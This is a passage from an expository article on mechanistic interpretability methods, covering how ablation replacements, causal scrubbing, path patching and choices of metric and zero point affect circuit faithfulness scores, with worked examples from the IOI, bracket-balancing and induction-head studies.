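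Gao and colleagues' main argument for averages is that they lead to more complete circuits than activations from a paired prompt do. In one task, a variable starts as either a set or a string, and the model later has to choose between code that fits one or the other, which requires keeping track of the variable's name. The two prompts in each pair use the same name and differ only in the variable's type. Replacement activations from the other prompt already contain the right name, so the circuit needn't include the parts that copy it. Averages over all the training data contain no particular name, so the circuit has to include those parts. In early experiments, the researchers found it much easier to get good scores with paired prompts, but the resulting circuits were unsatisfying.

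This argument doesn't fully answer Redwood's, because the two groups mean different things by resampling. Redwood recommends using activations from a random input, which would usually contain a different variable name. OpenAI objects to using activations from a closely matched input. Gao and colleagues concede that replacing a node with values drawn at random from the whole training distribution is a stricter test than using the mean, and much harder for their circuits to pass. They expect that full confidence will eventually require some form of causal scrubbing.

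Their safeguard can also miss errors. In Redwood's example, a researcher who used averages could wrongly propose a circuit of M1 and M3. Ablating that circuit would still break the model, because the model needs M1, so the check would not reveal that M2 was missing.

The choice between replacing an activation with samples and replacing it with their average matters less when the components that read the activation respond to it roughly linearly. Averaging the model's outputs over many samples then gives about the same result as running the model once on the average sample. The two results can differ more when later layers respond sharply to particular values. A researcher can check how much the choice matters by scoring the circuit both ways.

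### Optimal constants

Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), proposed a third answer, choosing the replacement that damages performance least. They distinguish *deletion*, where the model loses information it needed, from *spoofing*, where the replacement activation gives the model wrong or contradictory information. Both can damage performance, but only the damage from deletion shows how much the component contributed.

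Their example is a model with two possible inputs and two labels that uses one component to distinguish the inputs. If the model lost only that component's information, it should give each label a probability of 0.5, for an error of about 0.69 on the usual logarithmic scale. If a researcher inserts the component's value from the other input, the model gives the wrong label a probability of 1, and its error is infinite. The component carried the same information in both cases, so the difference in error comes entirely from spoofing.

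Optimal ablation replaces a component's activation with one constant for all inputs:

**a\* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(Mₐ(x), M(x))**

M(x) is the full model's output on input x, and Mₐ(x) is its output when the component's activation is fixed at a. L measures the difference between the two outputs. Li and Janson used KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. There is no formula for a\*, so they started from the component's mean activation and adjusted it step by step to reduce the average difference.

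Zero and the mean are also constants, so the best constant does at least as well as either. It also does at least as well as resampling from random inputs, because the average error from resampling is an average over the values that might be drawn, and none of them has a lower error than the best constant. If the model's output depends linearly on the activation, and L is squared distance, the best constant is the mean. Li and Janson therefore see their method as extending mean ablation to the nonlinear case.

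The guarantee covers only "total ablation", in which the replacement is independent of the current input. Adding noise doesn't qualify, because the result still contains the original value. Using a value from a matched prompt doesn't qualify either, because the two prompts share most of their tokens and the replacement can contain useful information about the current one.

In GPT-2 small on the IOI task, the optimal constant caused, for the median head or MLP layer, 11.1 per cent of the error from zero ablation, 17.7 per cent of that from resampling and 33.0 per cent of that from mean ablation. By this measure, about two thirds of a typical component's apparent importance under mean ablation comes from the replacement value rather than the loss of information.

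Li and Janson then searched for the best circuits under each method. At 1,000 edges, circuits tested with optimal constants had 32 per cent less error than circuits tested with matched prompts, 62 per cent less than with means, and 88 per cent less than with resampling. They also compared the circuits their algorithm found with the one that Wang and colleagues had put together by hand. Under the other replacements, the algorithm found smaller circuits with 84 to 85 per cent less error, which makes the hand-made circuit look badly chosen. Under optimal constants, the best circuit of the same size had only 29 per cent less error. Because the hand-made circuit was based on careful study, Li and Janson take the smaller gap as evidence that spoofing inflates the error of good circuits under the other methods.

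An optimal constant can also make a circuit look more faithful than it is. Li and Janson accept that the constant may activate mechanisms the model doesn't normally use for the task, particularly if several routes lead to the same answer. They think a model is unlikely to have many such dormant routes for a complex task, but they don't test this. Some spoofing can also remain, because a component that always sends a strong, specific signal may have no neutral value. The result is best read as what the circuit can achieve under favourable conditions. Turning it into a percentage also requires fitting constants for the empty circuit, so that both ends of the scale come from the same test.

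### Parts exempt from ablation

A test may also exempt parts of the model from removal, as Wang and colleagues did with the MLP layers. This can be reasonable if a researcher only wants to explain one stage of a computation, or has a method that works only for heads. But the exempt parts keep processing the current input, so whatever they contribute counts toward the circuit's score.

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) studied how Llama-3-8B does simple arithmetic written as symbols, as Python code or as a word problem. They looked for neurons that matter in all three formats and measured how well the model performs when it keeps only those. The test replaces the other MLP neurons from layer 16 upwards with averages. All the attention heads and the MLP neurons in the lower half of the model run normally. For addition and subtraction, the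 score approaches the full model's when roughly 100 to 500 neurons are kept in each layer.

In this test, 0 per cent is the performance of a model with every attention head and every MLP neuron ablated. An empty circuit could score well above zero because all the attention heads and half the MLP layers are exempt from ablation when a circuit is tested. Suppose a metric is 4.0 for the full model, 0 with everything ablated, 2.0 with only the exempt parts running and 3.5 with the circuit added. The published score would be 3.5/4.0, or 87.5 per cent, although the exempt parts alone would score 50 per cent. Measured from a baseline of 2.0, the circuit recovers 1.5 out of a possible 2.0, or 75 per cent.

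Naganna and colleagues handle this by limiting their claim to computation within the late MLP layers, leaving attention and the earlier layers intact. They also compare their circuit with equally large random sets of neurons, tested with the same components left intact. The circuit consistently did better.

Comparing a circuit with random heads can change how good its score looks. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues, 2026) found circuits for judging whether Indonesian text is positive, neutral or negative, and tested them on Indonesian and four related languages. Only attention heads were ablated, so every MLP layer kept running. In the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, circuits averaging 63 of the model's 512 heads kept between 81 and 103 per cent of the full model's accuracy, depending on the language. Random sets of the same size, drawn from heads outside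 the circuit, kept between 43 and 88 per cent. Some of the random sets' accuracy comes from guessing, since there are only three labels and the score doesn't subtract chance accuracy. The highest circuit score, 103 per cent for Buginese, beat the random heads by only 15 points, while the lowest, 81 per cent for Indonesian, beat them by 38.

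## Testing the explanation by causal scrubbing

Wang and colleagues calculated the IOI circuit's score of 87 per cent using only a list of the heads and positions to keep, so the score would have been the same if they had misdescribed every head. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, which Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues released in 2022, sets out a way to test both which parts of the model matter and what each one computes. The researcher states what each important part computes, and the test swaps activations between inputs wherever that statement implies that a swap should make no difference. Miller and colleagues give the example of a node that is supposed to detect whether the input is even. If it does only that, swapping its activation on one even input for its activation on another should make no difference.

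### From a statement to a set of swaps

In causal scrubbing, a hypothesis consists of a graph of the model's computation, a simpler graph of what the researcher thinks the model computes, and a list that matches each node of the simpler graph to a node of the model's graph. Any model node not on the list counts as unimportant. The researcher may redraw the model's graph beforehand, for example by splitting one component into several, as long as the outputs stay the same on every input.

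Redwood's example is a small model that reads three numbers and should answer yes if either of the first two exceeds 3. Nodes A, B and C each read all three numbers, and D combines their outputs into an answer. The hypothesis is that A checks whether the first number exceeds 3, B checks whether the second does, and D answers yes if either check is true. Under this hypothesis, C and the third number don't affect the answer.

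If the explanation is right, we can replace A's activation with its value on any input that gives the same result on A's check, and the same goes for B and D. Anything unimportant, including C's output and the second and third numbers as A reads them, can take its value from any input.

The first number goes to A, B and C, so changing it for B would also change it for A. To make all these swaps in one run, Redwood first copies parts of the graph until every path from the input to the output is separate and has its own copy of the input. This model has nine paths, because each of the three numbers can reach D through A, B or C. If every copy receives the same input, the expanded graph gives the model's usual answer.

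The algorithm then works backwards from the output:

1. Draw an example from the dataset, say (5, 6, 7). The right answer is yes, and the test will compare the final output with this answer.
2. Draw another example on which D's check also comes out as yes, say (2, 8, 1).
3. On (2, 8, 1), A's check fails and B's succeeds. For A, draw an example whose first number is 3 or less, say (1, 9, 4). For B, draw one whose second number exceeds 3, say (0, 5, 2). For C, draw anything, say (7, 3, 9).
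4. A is supposed to need only the first number of its example, which is 1. Take the other two from a random example such as (6, 2, 8), so that A runs on (1, 2, 8). Treat B in the same way, so that it keeps its 5 and runs on, say, (4, 5, 3).
5. Run D on the resulting outputs of A, B and C, and compare its answer with the one from step 1.
6. Repeat many times and average the error.

The test keeps only the original example's answer, but a model that works as described will still output yes. If A actually checks whether the first number exceeds 4, the test will sometimes replace a 5 with a 4, which will change A's output and raise the average error.

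In step 4, both unimportant numbers for A come from the same random example, and those for B come from a different one. Redwood chose this rule because sampling each unimportant input separately would make the result depend on how the researcher drew the graph. A layer of eight heads would receive one random example if drawn as a single node and eight if drawn as separate heads.

*Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical account of such tests, points out that causal scrubbing uses the simpler graph only to choose which inputs to swap in. The paper contrasts this with methods that change a value in the simpler graph and check that the model responds in the matching way. Causal scrubbing checks only that the researcher has sorted the inputs into the right groups. For example, "A checks whether the number exceeds 3" and "A checks whether the number is 3 or less" produce the same groups, so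 they permit the same swaps.

### The bracket-balancing model

Redwood tried the method on a small transformer trained to decide whether a string of up to 40 brackets is balanced. The model has three layers with two attention heads each, and it is right 99.99 per cent of the time on the random strings used for the test.

A string is balanced if it has as many opening as closing brackets and never closes a bracket that hasn't been opened. The string "())(" has two of each but fails the second condition. Redwood's researchers thought two heads compare the counts and check that the string starts with an opening bracket, while a third head checks the nesting. The model appears to check the nesting from right to left. At each position, it estimates what proportion of the brackets from there to the end are opening brackets. If more than half are, some bracket is never closed.

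They reported the results as loss recovered:

**loss recovered = (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled loss − model's loss)**

Pairing the model's outputs with labels from the wrong strings gave a shuffled loss of 4.30, and the intact model's loss was 0.0003. A scrubbed loss of 1.22 therefore gives (4.30 − 1.22) / 4.30, or 72 per cent.

| What the hypothesis specifies | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
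| What the three heads check | 93% |
| The same, plus how the two counting heads get their information | 88% |
| The same as the top row, plus how the nesting head gets its information | 84% |
| All of the above | 72% |

The scores fall as the claims become more specific, because each added detail permits more swaps. Under the broad claim, each of the three heads runs on a single string. Under the full hypothesis, one run of the model combines pieces of up to 51 different strings, 42 of them feeding the nesting head alone.

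With so many swaps, small inaccuracies add up. The nesting head signals an unbalanced string if it detects a problem at any position. Suppose the description of its input is slightly wrong, so that each swapped-in activation has a 2 per cent chance of containing a false alarm. Over 40 positions, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55 per cent. The shortfalls in the table also add up almost exactly. The account of the counting heads falls 12 points short of 100, the account of the nesting head falls 16 short, and the two together fall 28 short.

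A better explanation can therefore have a lower score. The vaguest claim, that the whole model computes whether the string is balanced, recovers 100 per cent of the loss because it allows outputs to be swapped only between strings with the same label. Scores are easiest to compare between hypotheses that are equally specific.

Even then, a score is hard to interpret without a baseline. The 88 per cent hypothesis includes the claim that the counting heads rely on a particular head in the first layer. When the researchers randomised that head's output along this route, the score was still 84 per cent, so only four points depend on the claim. The full hypothesis scored 72 per cent, which corresponds to a higher loss than always making the same well-chosen guess.

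### Induction heads

The other test case was a language model with two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLPs. Two heads in the second layer are induction heads. The name "Dursley" consists of the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". If the name has already appeared and the text now ends in "Durs", an induction head attends to the token after the earlier "urs" and raises the probability of "ley".

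An attention head has three inputs. It compares the query, which comes from the current position, with the keys, which come from earlier positions, and copies the values from the positions that match. In the simple account of induction, the query is the current token, here "urs". The key is the information that the earlier "ley" came after "urs", which a previous-token head in the first layer provides. The value is the token "ley" itself.

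*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, Redwood's write-up, measures only what the two induction heads contribute. On text chosen so that induction would often help, replacing their outputs with those from unrelated text raised the model's loss from 0.160 to 0.213. This difference of 0.053 counts as 100 per cent, so an explanation that scores 50 per cent recovers about 0.027. The researchers scrubbed the query, key and value separately, then together.

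| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds what all first-layer heads pass on from the current or previous token, using attention patterns from unrelated text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Lets queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leaves the previous-token head and three other first-layer heads unscrubbed | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
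| Ends that exemption and adds, for the queries only, a claim about what the three other heads do | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The additions to the simple account describe things the model does. First-layer heads often attend partly to the current token, which changes that token's representation before an induction head reads it. Matching on several tokens lets an induction head respond more strongly when "D" and "urs" both match than when only "urs" does. The three other heads attend to every earlier copy of the current token, and an average attention pattern represents this badly because the copies can be anywhere in the text.

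Redwood's final figure is 86 per cent. An earlier version scored 91, but only by letting four heads run freely, without any account of what they do. In the final version, these heads no longer run freely. For the queries, the test treats the three heads that attend to copies of the current token as if they attended only to the current token itself. This lowers the query score by just one point, because every copy gives a first-layer head the same information. For the keys, the test goes back to the earlier treatment based on the last three tokens. The key score falls from 97 to 91 per cent, which explains most of the drop in the combined score.

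In every row, the combined score is within about two percentage points of the product of the three separate scores. For the simple account, the product is 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 = 0.36, and the measured combined score is 0.35. Testing only the separate parts would have made the simple account look much better than the combined test does.

However, this experiment used only part of the method. Redwood's researchers specified which routes carry important information and replaced what travelled along the others, but they didn't assign a meaning such as "marks the token after 'urs'" to each node. The 86 per cent is therefore evidence about where the computation happens, in finer detail than a list of heads gives.

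### Path patching as a test of hypotheses

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues at Redwood developed this simpler procedure into a separate method in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023). A hypothesis is a set of paths that supposedly matter. To test it, they copy the graph as before, feed the real input to those paths, and feed a single other input to all the rest. Wang and colleagues had used path patching to search for heads, whereas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used it to test a complete claim about which paths a behaviour depends on.

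The method also compares the patched and original models on each input before averaging:

**proportion explained = 1 − (average change under the hypothesis / average change when no path counts as important)**

Each change is an absolute value, so increases and decreases don't cancel. Suppose patching raises the loss by 0.3 on one text and lowers it by 0.3 on another. The average loss stays the same, but the average change is 0.3. If the average change would be 0.6 with no paths treated as important, the hypothesis explains 50 per cent.

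Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used this measure on induction heads in a two-layer model of the same design. Their version of the simple account explained 28.2 per cent. Adding what the first-layer heads pass on from nearby tokens raised this to 48.6 per cent, mainly by improving the account of the queries and values. The corresponding scores in Redwood's earlier experiment were 35 and 62 per cent. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the later experiment used ordinary text, without selecting tokens where induction helps, and defined the paths slightly differently. But in both experiments, the simple account missed most of what these heads contribute.

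### The indirect-object circuit again

Variengien later tested the IOI circuit with causal scrubbing while working at Redwood. The setup resembled that of the induction experiments. Routes in the circuit received the real prompt, and all other routes received a prompt from the same template with different names.

In the more lenient version, MLP layers could process information on every route through the circuit, since the paper had made no claims about them. The scrubbed model kept 50 per cent of the original logit difference, with a standard deviation of 57 points. In the stricter version, only direct connections between heads counted inside the circuit, although information could still reach the circuit's early heads through any component. The scrubbed model then kept 22 per cent, with a standard deviation of 64 points, compared with the published 87 per cent.

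The standard deviations describe how much individual prompts differ. Variengien used 100 prompts, so the uncertainty in each average is about a tenth as large, or roughly 6 points, and chance can't explain the distance from 87. But the spread suggests that on many prompts the scrubbed model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one. Variengien didn't know the cause but suspected that different names trigger different mechanisms in the model.

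He gave two reasons for the drop. Resampling did more damage than averaging in this case, and the new test kept chosen paths instead of whole nodes, which removed the direct path from the induction heads to the name movers. He concluded that the explanation was worse than the 87 per cent had led him to think, but not so much worse that he seriously doubted the paper's claims. He guessed that the circuit is one of the best small sets of paths for describing how the model does the task, and that many other paths matter but nobody knows how to describe them briefly.

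His reading is reasonable. Both tests suggest that the 26 heads account for much of the model's behavior, but the new test casts doubt on whether the connections in the paper's diagram are enough to explain it.

### How a wrong explanation can pass

Shlegeris, another of the method's authors, later regretted presenting causal scrubbing as a test of hypotheses. He would rather have said that it computes a strong prediction from a hypothesis, namely that all the permitted swaps together will leave average performance unchanged. If the prediction fails, something is wrong with the hypothesis, but a false hypothesis can also lead to a true prediction, and researchers have found several ways this happens.

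If two features always have the same value in the dataset, they permit the same swaps, so the test can't show which one the model uses. Strongly correlated features cause nearly as much trouble. In the bracket model, Redwood's researchers first hypothesised that the counting heads only compare the counts, and this hypothesis scored 88 per cent. Adding the check on the opening bracket raised the score to 93 per cent, but no one could have told from the first score that a check was missing.

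A related problem is that the test does not check how each node computes its output. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (Scheurer et al., 2023) points out that the label "sorts the list" will pass whichever sorting method the model uses. To identify the method, the researcher has to break it into steps and match each step to its own node.

Causal scrubbing only allows swaps between inputs that have exactly the same value for a feature. If a head tracks a continuous quantity, an input with a value of 0.501 can't replace one with a value of 0.500, and if no other input in the dataset shares a feature's value, there is nothing to swap in. Redwood's researchers experimented with a version that allows approximate matches but left several conceptual problems unsolved.

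An explanation can score well under causal scrubbing even if it omits important components, when some of those components hinder the task. If a researcher overlooks the negative name movers in the IOI circuit, for example, scrubbing removes their effect, which raises performance. That gain can offset the loss from a helpful component that the explanation also omits.

Scrubbing can also remove harmful noise. Suppose two parts of a model always add the same random error to its output. Their combined error has four times the variance of either one. If the test takes the two parts from different inputs, their errors partly cancel, and the combined error has only twice the variance of either one. Something like this happened with the bracket model. Splitting the nesting head's input into pieces and drawing them from separate strings made the hypothesis more specific, yet the score rose from 77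 to 84 per cent because misleading signals averaged out. The researchers concluded that the gain wasn't legitimate.

Redwood also constructed an example in which a false hypothesis makes the model look far better than it is. A model has to guess the last bit of a scrambled number, which it cannot compute, in a game with easy and hard rounds. On easy rounds, a right answer earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. On hard rounds, a right answer earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. Answering "I don't know" scores 0. The model guesses on easy rounds and says it doesn't know on hard ones, for an average of 0.25 points.

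The false hypothesis is that the model gives its guess on easy rounds and the correct answer on hard ones. When the test scrubs a hard round, it swaps in another round on which the hypothesis gives the same answer. Half the time, this is an easy round where the model happened to guess that answer. The swap then supplies a correct answer that the model never had, and the scrubbed model earns 10 points. Hard rounds average 5 points and easy ones 0.25, so the overall average rises from 0.25 to about 2.6.

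**Opposite errors that cancel.** Scheurer and colleagues tested the method on small programs whose workings they knew. For a program that adds four numbers in a fixed order, they tried 24 hypotheses about the order. The method did well in one respect, because the scrubbed loss rose as the hypothesis got more of the steps wrong. The loss was zero for the right order, and also when they only swapped the two numbers that the program adds together first.

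Another of their examples shows how averaging can hide an error. A program adds up a list and then mistakenly adds 2, so it is always wrong by 2. The last number in the list is either 1 or −1, with equal probability. A false hypothesis leaves that number out, so the test replaces it at random. Half the time the replacement is the same number and the error is still 2. A quarter of the time a −1 replaces a 1, which cancels the program's mistake and reduces the error to 0. In the remaining quarter a 1 replaces a −1, and the error is 4. The average is still 2, so the false hypothesis recovers 100 per cent of the loss.

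This kind of cancellation can happen only if the model makes mistakes, because a perfect model can't improve on any input. Scheurer and colleagues therefore advise particular caution when the model does badly on the task.

### Per-sample losses and adversaries

The simplest remedy for cancellation is to compare the losses on each input. In the addition example, scrubbing changes the error by 2 on half of the inputs, so the average change is 1 and the mistake is obvious. The proportion explained in path patching uses the same idea. Researchers at Redwood had also begun to look at losses on individual samples by the time Scheurer and colleagues published.

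Redwood preferred averages because some of a model's behaviour is noise, and an explanation of why the model performs well shouldn't have to reproduce every random fluctuation. In the discussion of Scheurer and colleagues' examples, a critic replied that apparent noise may come from a real mechanism. A heuristic that helps on some inputs and hurts on others might make no difference to the average on one dataset and be crucial on another. If an explanation is meant to predict how the model will behave on new data, the critic's argument for checking individual inputs seems stronger. The same runs supply both figures, so reporting both takes little extra work.

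Checking individual inputs doesn't address missing inhibitory parts or correlated features. For these, Redwood proposed an adversary, which could be a person or a search algorithm, that adds detail to the hypothesis. The combined hypothesis permits a swap only if both the original and the addition permit it. If an addition changes the score a lot, the original left out something that matters. For example, an adversary could add the negative name movers to an IOI hypothesis. In the bracket model, it could require all the pieces of the nesting head's input to come from the same string, which would lower the score from 84 back to 77 per cent.

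Shlegeris later described a closely related test. A hypothesis permits many sets of swaps, and if it is true, none of them should affect performance. The researcher can therefore look for the permitted set that lowers performance the most instead of making every permitted swap at once. One of Scheurer's co-authors agreed that this would avoid the cancellation in their examples, but thought that a worst-case score might give less information about how wrong a hypothesis is.

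Redwood did not solve the main difficulty with the adversary, which is that it may divide the model's computation in a way that is incompatible with the original hypothesis, leaving no obvious way to combine the two. Redwood also had no good method for rewarding specific explanations over vague ones.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) applies a similar idea in a narrower setting. It splits a model's weight matrices into small components and learns how much each one matters on a given input. Components that don't matter should be removable in any combination and to any degree, which is much stricter than requiring that the output be preserved when all of them are removed together. There are too many combinations to try, so training uses some random ones and some that an optimiser has chosen to damage the output as much as possible. These removals test claims about which components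 matter, but not descriptions of what the components compute.

### What became of the method

Redwood stopped working on interpretability a few months after releasing causal scrubbing, partly because of the low scores. In a later review posted under the original article, Shlegeris still called the method's measure by far the most reasonable one available. But he had concluded that very faithful explanations of realistic models weren't feasible, and he wished the group had never tried to produce them. He recommended judging research on model internals by its usefulness for practical tasks.

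Shlegeris thought few others had taken up the method because it is a nuisance to implement, it makes explanations look bad, and interpretability researchers don't put much effort into checking whether their explanations are faithful. Another researcher replied that the method had been used with some success on very small models. For instance, an explanation of how toy networks do modular arithmetic held up well.

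The percentages were also hard to interpret. A few months after the release, one of the method's authors wrote that their biggest regret was thinking they knew what the percentages meant. A result of 95 per cent would have suggested that an explanation was basically correct. A middling score could mean that the explanation was mostly right with minor omissions or that it was too incomplete to be useful, and the author couldn't say which.

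Causal scrubbing also requires a lot of computation. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) calls it impractical for even somewhat complicated hypotheses, because the number of paths grows exponentially and each requires part of a model run. The paper's circuit discovery method, ACDC, grew out of causal scrubbing. It removes an edge if doing so makes the hypothesis only slightly worse by the scrubbing criterion. Each check is fast because ACDC considers only which edges matter, not what the nodes represent. The paper suggests using ACDC for a rough search, then causal scrubbing to test the resulting explanation.

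Opinions differ on how strict causal scrubbing is. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) ranks it as the most permissive of three formal tests, the others being full causal abstraction and a compromise between the two. But Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev (2023), in *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*, had found that each test accepts some hypotheses that at least one of the others rejects. If so, the three can't be ranked by strictness, because a hypothesis can pass one test and fail a supposedly weaker one.

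By 2026, causal scrubbing had influenced more research than had used it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still lists it as one of two popular ways to check a claim about a circuit. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) credits it with making resampling a common alternative to averaging. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) applies its principle to transformers trained on artificial sequences generated by a known process, so the researchers can check a proposed explanation against that process.

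Researchers have also begun to use language models to propose and test explanations. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), an agent hypothesizes what one component does, designs an intervention to test a prediction of that hypothesis, and forms a new one if the prediction fails. As in causal scrubbing, the experiment depends on what the component is supposed to compute. But the agent chooses a single experiment for a single component, so the procedure doesn't test whether the descriptions of all the components hold at once.

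## Choosing the metric and the points that count as 0 and 100 per cent

The same run of a model can yield different faithfulness percentages, depending on the metric chosen and which of its values count as 0 and 100 per cent.

### What counts as zero

In the IOI test, the full model had an average logit difference of 3.56 and the circuit 3.10. The circuit's faithfulness percentage depends on the value the researcher assigns to the empty circuit.

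| Empty circuit | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.10 / 3.56 | 87% |
| 1 | 2.10 / 2.56 | 82% |
| −1 | 4.10 / 4.56 | 90% |

The circuit falls short of the full model by 0.46 in every row. A lower zero point makes the scale longer, so the same shortfall is a smaller percentage of it.

Wang and colleagues' definition of faithfulness doesn't subtract the result of an empty circuit, and Miller and colleagues kept that definition when they re-tested the circuit. Several later papers subtract this result but define the empty circuit in different ways. Marks and colleagues set every node to its average, as does *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. *Same Task, Different Circuits*, a study of models that accept both images and text, replaces every component's activation with its value on a prompt that has a different answer. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery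 of LLMs* subtracts the model's result on the corrupted prompt, which is what an empty circuit of edges would produce. In *Slaying the Hydra*, 0 per cent is the result of patching every candidate component.

Replacement values from a prompt with the opposite answer can give the empty circuit a logit difference far below zero. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3.5 on the clean prompt, which counts as 100 per cent, and −3.5 on the corrupted one, which counts as 0 per cent. A circuit with no preference between the two answers then scores 50 per cent. *Same Task, Different Circuits* requires a score of over 80 per cent. On the scale in this example, a circuit reaches 80 per cent with a logit difference of 2.1, which is only 60 per cent of the full model's.

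Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn of a related error. A corrupted run usually gives the wrong answer a high probability, so an intervention that damages the model and makes all words more equally likely will lower that probability and thus raise the logit difference. They advise checking the two answers' logits separately to see which one moved.

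The zero point can come from changing the model's activations instead of the prompt. To study how models refuse harmful requests, *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* compares a normal run with one in which the researchers remove a direction associated with refusal from the activations. The metric measures how strongly the activations point in that direction at a chosen layer. The paper calls the result a "reconstruction circuit" because it depends on these end points and may not show how refusal normally arises from the input.

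### The bracket model and the constant guess

The choice of zero point had a much larger effect in Redwood's test of the bracket-balancing model. The full hypothesis's loss of 1.22 counted as 72 per cent recovered, on a scale from 4.30 (shuffled labels) to 0.0003 (the intact model). But only 26 per cent of the test strings are balanced. A program that ignored the string and always gave "balanced" a probability of 26 per cent would have a lower loss than the full hypothesis:

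**−(0.26 × ln 0.26 + 0.74 × ln 0.74) = 0.573**

Redwood's formula would give this constant guess a score of (4.30 − 0.573) / (4.30 − 0.0003), or about 87 per cent. Redwood didn't publish this percentage.

Shuffling produces such a high loss because the model nearly always gives its answer a probability close to 1. After shuffling, about 39 per cent of the strings have a label that contradicts the model's output. Each of these strings has a loss of about 11, which means the correct label received a probability of less than 1 in 50,000. The constant guess avoids this penalty because it never gives the correct label a probability close to 0.

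The table rescales Redwood's results so that the constant guess counts as 0 per cent. The last column and the constant guess's scores are calculated from the published figures, and most of the losses are calculated back from rounded percentages.

| What the hypothesis specifies | Loss | Shuffled labels as 0% | Constant guess as 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the three heads check | 0.30 | 93% | about 47% |
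| The same, plus how the counting heads get their information | 0.52 | 88% | about 10% |
| The same as the top row, plus how the nesting head gets its information | 0.69 | 84% | about −20% |
| All of the above | 1.22 | 72% | about −113% |
| *Constant guess* | 0.573 | 87% | 0% |

Changing the zero point keeps the hypotheses in the same order but makes the gaps between them about 7.5 times as large. A reader of the third column would think all four hypotheses did well, but the last column shows that two of them did worse than a guess that ignores the string.

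Redwood Research knew that a calibrated guess would have a lower loss, but chose shuffled labels because it wanted to explain why the model makes its guesses. Shuffling gives the loss expected if the model's outputs had nothing to do with its inputs, which is what someone with no idea how the model works could propose. The group also warned that the percentage is "not very meaningful as a fraction" and described it as an aid for comparing losses.

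Commenting on the results, one of the researchers acknowledged that the full hypothesis did worse than a constant guess but argued that it was still meaningful. The scrubbed model is very confident, so its mistakes add a lot to the loss, and the researcher expected that recalibrating its outputs would bring the loss well below that of the constant guess. The researcher also conceded that the write-up should probably have included this comparison. A commenter did not object in principle to evaluations that leave a model worse than a constant guess, but thought nobody else should be expected to care about such numbers without very extensive justification.

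One of Redwood's other results supports the researcher's argument. Under one version of the hypothesis about the counting heads, the scrubbed model had a loss of 0.56, barely better than the constant guess, yet it classified 87 per cent of strings correctly, compared with 74 per cent for always answering "unbalanced". That hypothesis therefore preserved useful information about the strings, even though overconfident mistakes kept the loss high. For the full hypothesis, the benefit of recalibration was only a prediction. The commenter's objection to the 72 per cent figure seems fair, and anyone reporting loss recovered should also give the score of a constant guess.

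### Scores above 100 and below 0

Scores above 100 per cent usually come from leaving out inhibitory parts, such as the IOI circuit's negative name movers. Suppose a model's helpful parts add 6.0 to the logit difference and its inhibitory parts subtract 2.5, for a total of 3.5. If the empty circuit's value is 0, a circuit with all the helpful parts and none of the inhibitory ones scores 6.0 / 3.5, or 171 per cent.

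A circuit with half the helpful components and no inhibitory ones scores 3.0/3.5, or 86 per cent. This score is more misleading than 171 per cent because it looks like an ordinary good result. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem, since a researcher who has found only half of the helpful components can appear to have recovered all of the model's performance.

*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024) reports scores of 0.20 and 3.48 for two circuits in Pythia-70M. The paper studies garden-path sentences, which lead the reader to expect one structure and then turn out to have another. For example, "After the politician signed the bill" could continue with a comma, if the politician signed the bill, or with "was", if "the bill" begins a new clause. "The guitarist knew the song" could end there or continue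 with "was". The metric compares the logits of the two continuations.

The circuit for sentences like the guitarist one had 155 sparse features and scored 0.20. The circuit for sentences like the politician one had 65 features and scored 3.48, or 348 per cent. The corresponding circuits in a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, scored 0.07 and 0.23.

Hanna and Mueller think the circuit that scored 3.48 probably lacks many of the features that favour the comma. Their search selected features with large effects in either direction, but many smaller effects can add up. When they lowered the threshold for including a feature, the score moved slowly and unevenly towards 1. Getting close to 1 took many hundreds of features in Pythia-70M and more than 1,000 in Gemma-2-2B, too many to interpret by hand.

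Hanna and Mueller could still test the features they had found. They reversed the model's preference on the politician sentences by turning up features that respond to subjects, turning off features that respond to objects and adjusting those that mark the ends of clauses. Changing the same number of random features did not reverse it. This is good evidence about what those features do, although Hanna and Mueller don't claim to have found the full mechanism.

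A score below 0 means that the circuit did worse than the value that counts as 0. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 3.56 and a circuit's is −0.5, so the circuit gives the wrong name a higher logit than the right one. If no empty-circuit value is subtracted, the score is −14 per cent. If an empty-circuit value of −1 is subtracted from both, the score is 11 per cent, although the circuit still ranks the wrong name higher. The scale is reversed on prompts where the full model does worse than the empty circuit. If the full model's value is −0.2, the empty circuit's is 0 and the circuit's is 0.4, the circuit scores −200 per cent even though it ranks the right answer higher.

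*Same Task, Different Circuits* says that subtracting the empty circuit typically keeps scores between 0 and 1, but nothing in the formula guarantees this. Researchers deal with scores above 100 per cent in different ways:

- *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* reports them unchanged and calls them overshoot.
- *Slaying the Hydra* caps faithfulness at 1 when it calculates a summary score, so overshooting earns neither credit nor a penalty.
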